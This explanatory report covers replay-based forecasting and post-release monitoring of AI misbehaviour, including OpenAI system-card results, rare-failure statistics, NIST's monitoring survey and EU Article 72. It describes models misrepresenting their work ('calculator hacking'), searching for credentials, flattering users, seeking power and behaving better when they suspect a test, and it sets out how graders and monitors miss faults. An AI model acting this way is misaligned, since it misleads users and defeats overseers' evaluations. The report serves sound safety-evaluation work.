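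A simpler forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but it was no better overall on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance. OpenAI emphasises that replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but it was more accurate in only three of the other nine. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories whose rates change that much, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

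These forecasts also came too late to inform the launch. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results, but this doesn't show how well the March forecasts would have guided a decision.

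### Why the forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service or because users send different things to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where only the first applies. Differences between the replay and the live service accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The observed rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

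The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it. Anthropic's plan to run evaluations on its production servers addresses the same weakness. In the GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026, OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of only 1.2. This is encouraging, but it measures how well OpenAI can reproduce a past deployment.

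OpenAI forecast that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Its statistical test allows a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and does not correct for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be noise.

The card does not compare the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, because OpenAI had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison. The published figures suggest that such changes can have a large effect. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy. In July it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a direct comparison of the two models showed no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come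 from the measurement or the choice of conversations. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps the old method running long enough to apply it to the real traffic.

### Replaying tasks that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, change them and contact other services. If a developer let an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Isolating the test is harder than it seems, since several laboratories found in 2026 that test environments they had thought were isolated were not.

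OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated run of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

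In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers use the model differently.

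Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Replay had seemed to solve this problem for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of those from conventional evaluations. The coding replay was less convincing, as Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI removed the tasks where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation for the improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

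### Graded and ungraded behaviour

A replay covers what users send, but graders score only what someone chose to measure. Suppose OpenAI had replayed 100,000 conversations with its flattering update of April 2025. Some users would almost certainly have asked for an opinion on a business idea, and the model would have praised bad ones. But the later study's 20 categories don't include flattery. Graders using those categories might have flagged the reply to the user who had stopped taking medication, because one category covers reinforcing delusional beliefs, but they would have had no reason to flag the praise for the soggy cereal cafe.

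The open-ended audit is meant to catch what the list omits. Williams and colleagues retrospectively applied it to a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of what the audit can find. The audit also covered only misaligned behaviour. An extra line of formatting marks above a piece of code is not misaligned, so the audit would miss it even if the line broke the online shop's software.

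OpenAI points out that the method can apply to any property of a reply. The shop could replay last month's requests on a new model version and run its contract tests on the replies. That would cover unusual requests its engineers would never have invented, though the tests would still check only the properties the engineers had thought of.

An experiment in the GPT-5.5 system card suggests that graders usually notice a serious fault missing from their instructions but often underrate it. OpenAI took real cases of misbehaviour by coding agents, deleted the relevant category from the grader's instructions and regraded them. Of the cases with a severity of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so a serious fault of an unfamiliar kind would probably be graded as moderate and might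 go unread. OpenAI was working on extra steps to bring unusual lower-graded cases to reviewers' attention.

Graders can also report faults that don't exist. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations, which it does to protect privacy, makes some accurate replies look like fabricated facts. In another test, GPT-5.5 appeared to produce more hateful content than its predecessor, but an investigation traced the increase to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

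### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, but some users have donated their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, on five OpenAI models. The average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44, while Williams and colleagues reported 1.75 for a replay of recent private conversations. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for data two to three years old.

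Some forecasts were very poor, which the average does not show. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work. Outsiders can use these conversations to check for common faults in chat, but they still depend on the developer's figures for agents.

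### What a clean test can rule out

Some failures are too rare to appear in any replay of a practical size. The calculation that gave the online shop's 300 clean replies an upper limit of about 1% works for any number *n* of independent tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible follows from:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
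|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with 3,000 failures in ten million uses of the model. Sheahan and Carroll make the same calculation for their 100,000 conversations.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 / *n*. Rewording one question 100 times does not give 100 independent tests, because a model that answers one version correctly will probably answer the others correctly too.

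An unfamiliar fault may have to occur several times before anyone recognises it as a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. To be reasonably sure of ten occurrences, allowing for bad luck and for up to ten unknown kinds of fault, they needed a rate that would produce 20 on average:

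20 / 700,000 = 1 in 35,000

The audit found nothing new, so any unknown fault was probably rarer than the detection limit. A fault just below that limit could still occur about 285 times in ten million replies. Also, nobody has tested the assumption that the audit always catches a fault that occurs ten times.

OpenAI gives a practical limit of one in 200,000 messages for replay. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

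### Forecasting failures that have not happened

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast behaviour that may be too rare to appear in a test. For each query in a sample, the tester estimates the probability that it will produce a particular unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Even if no query triggers the behaviour during the test, some are more likely to do so than others. The highest elicitation probability rises predictably as the sample grows, so the tester can extrapolate it to a much larger number of queries.

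A simplified example with invented numbers shows the idea:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

In this example, the highest probability that any single query triggers the behaviour rises a hundredfold each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Ten thousand queries would almost certainly produce no failure, but the trend implies that a million would include a query that triggers the behaviour about one in every ten times it is run.

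Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts predicted the emergence of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. Testers could then use 10,000 queries to forecast behaviour across ten million, the gap in the calculation above. A thousandfold was the furthest their forecasts reached, so it would be unwise to expect that range for every behaviour. The extrapolation can also fail if later users send kinds of queries missing from the sample. Testers also have to name the behaviour first, so the method can't identify new behaviours to check.

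Another approach is to oversample conversations in which a failure is likely and then correct for it, which Williams and colleagues suggest as an extension of replay. Suppose 1% of conversations concern medication. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of them, but the tester draws 50,000 from this group instead. If 50 of those fail, the failure rate in the group is 0.1%, and its contribution to the overall rate is:

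1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

The random sample would have contained one such failure on average, too few for a useful estimate. But the tester must already suspect that the failures involve medication.

Testers may also want to see what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of behaviours such as profanity or an unexpected change of language. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which samples the model until it has produced real examples and then fine-tunes a copy on them. For the rarest failures, however, collecting those first examples may take millions of attempts.

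### NIST's survey of monitoring

Tests before release will miss some faults, so monitoring afterwards is important. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties. To prepare the report, NIST held three workshops with more than 200 experts from universities, companies and federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the agency considers the field fragmented.

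NIST divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are illustrations, several of them based on the cases described earlier.

| Category | Example of a question for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the scribe's notes still accurate? |
| Operations | Do requests reach the right servers? |
| Human factors | Do doctors still read the notes before signing them? |
| Security | Can an outsider manipulate the system? |
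| Compliance | Does the hospital keep the records that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | How does widespread use affect employment? |

*NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a short news brief, mentions drift and fragmented logging among the complications. Drift is hard to interpret because the users change as well as the system. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes in the system prompt. A sudden rise in misbehaviour can therefore come from a fault in the model, a change in the product or a change in who is using it, such as at the start of the school year.

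Logs can be split across several organisations. If an AI scribe adds a made-up allergy to a patient's note, the clinic has the final note, the scribe's vendor may have the transcript, and the company that runs the underlying model knows which server handled the request. None of them can trace the error alone, and patient privacy limits what they may share.

Monitoring can also lack ground truth, meaning a reliable record of the right answer. The evaluations of the sepsis alert had no such record for cases that everyone overlooked. A company that monitors a chatbot usually doesn't know whether the user's business failed or the relationship advice was sound. It can have another AI model grade the replies, but this has the same weaknesses as in a replay.

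NIST (2026) leaves several basic questions open, including how often to monitor, whether that should depend on the level of risk, and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. Some developers have started monitoring before these questions are settled. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it began to monitor all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes considerable computing power. This monitoring is designed to detect misaligned behaviour, so even if it works perfectly, it might not report a change in the format of a reply.

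### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

NIST's report is not binding, but the EU has made some monitoring compulsory. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to set up a post-market monitoring system. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation, and their monitoring effort should be proportionate to the risk.

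The duty will have little practical effect for some time, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because many people depend on it, so Article 72 would not have applied to most of the faults in ChatGPT and Claude described earlier.

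Neither NIST's report nor Article 72 requires anyone to list what users depend on. NIST's categories, especially functionality and human factors, give an organisation a reason to consider it. Monitoring under Article 72 is based on the Act's requirements, such as accuracy, and on the purpose the provider intended. An employer whose software rejects every applicant below a fixed score is in the same position as the team that deleted mail by its spam score. If an update makes the scores more accurate but lower, the provider's monitoring may show an improvement while the employer rejects people it would have interviewed. The provider can learn of this dependence only if the employer reports it. Article 72 allows for data from the organisations that use a system, but the provider decides what to ask them.
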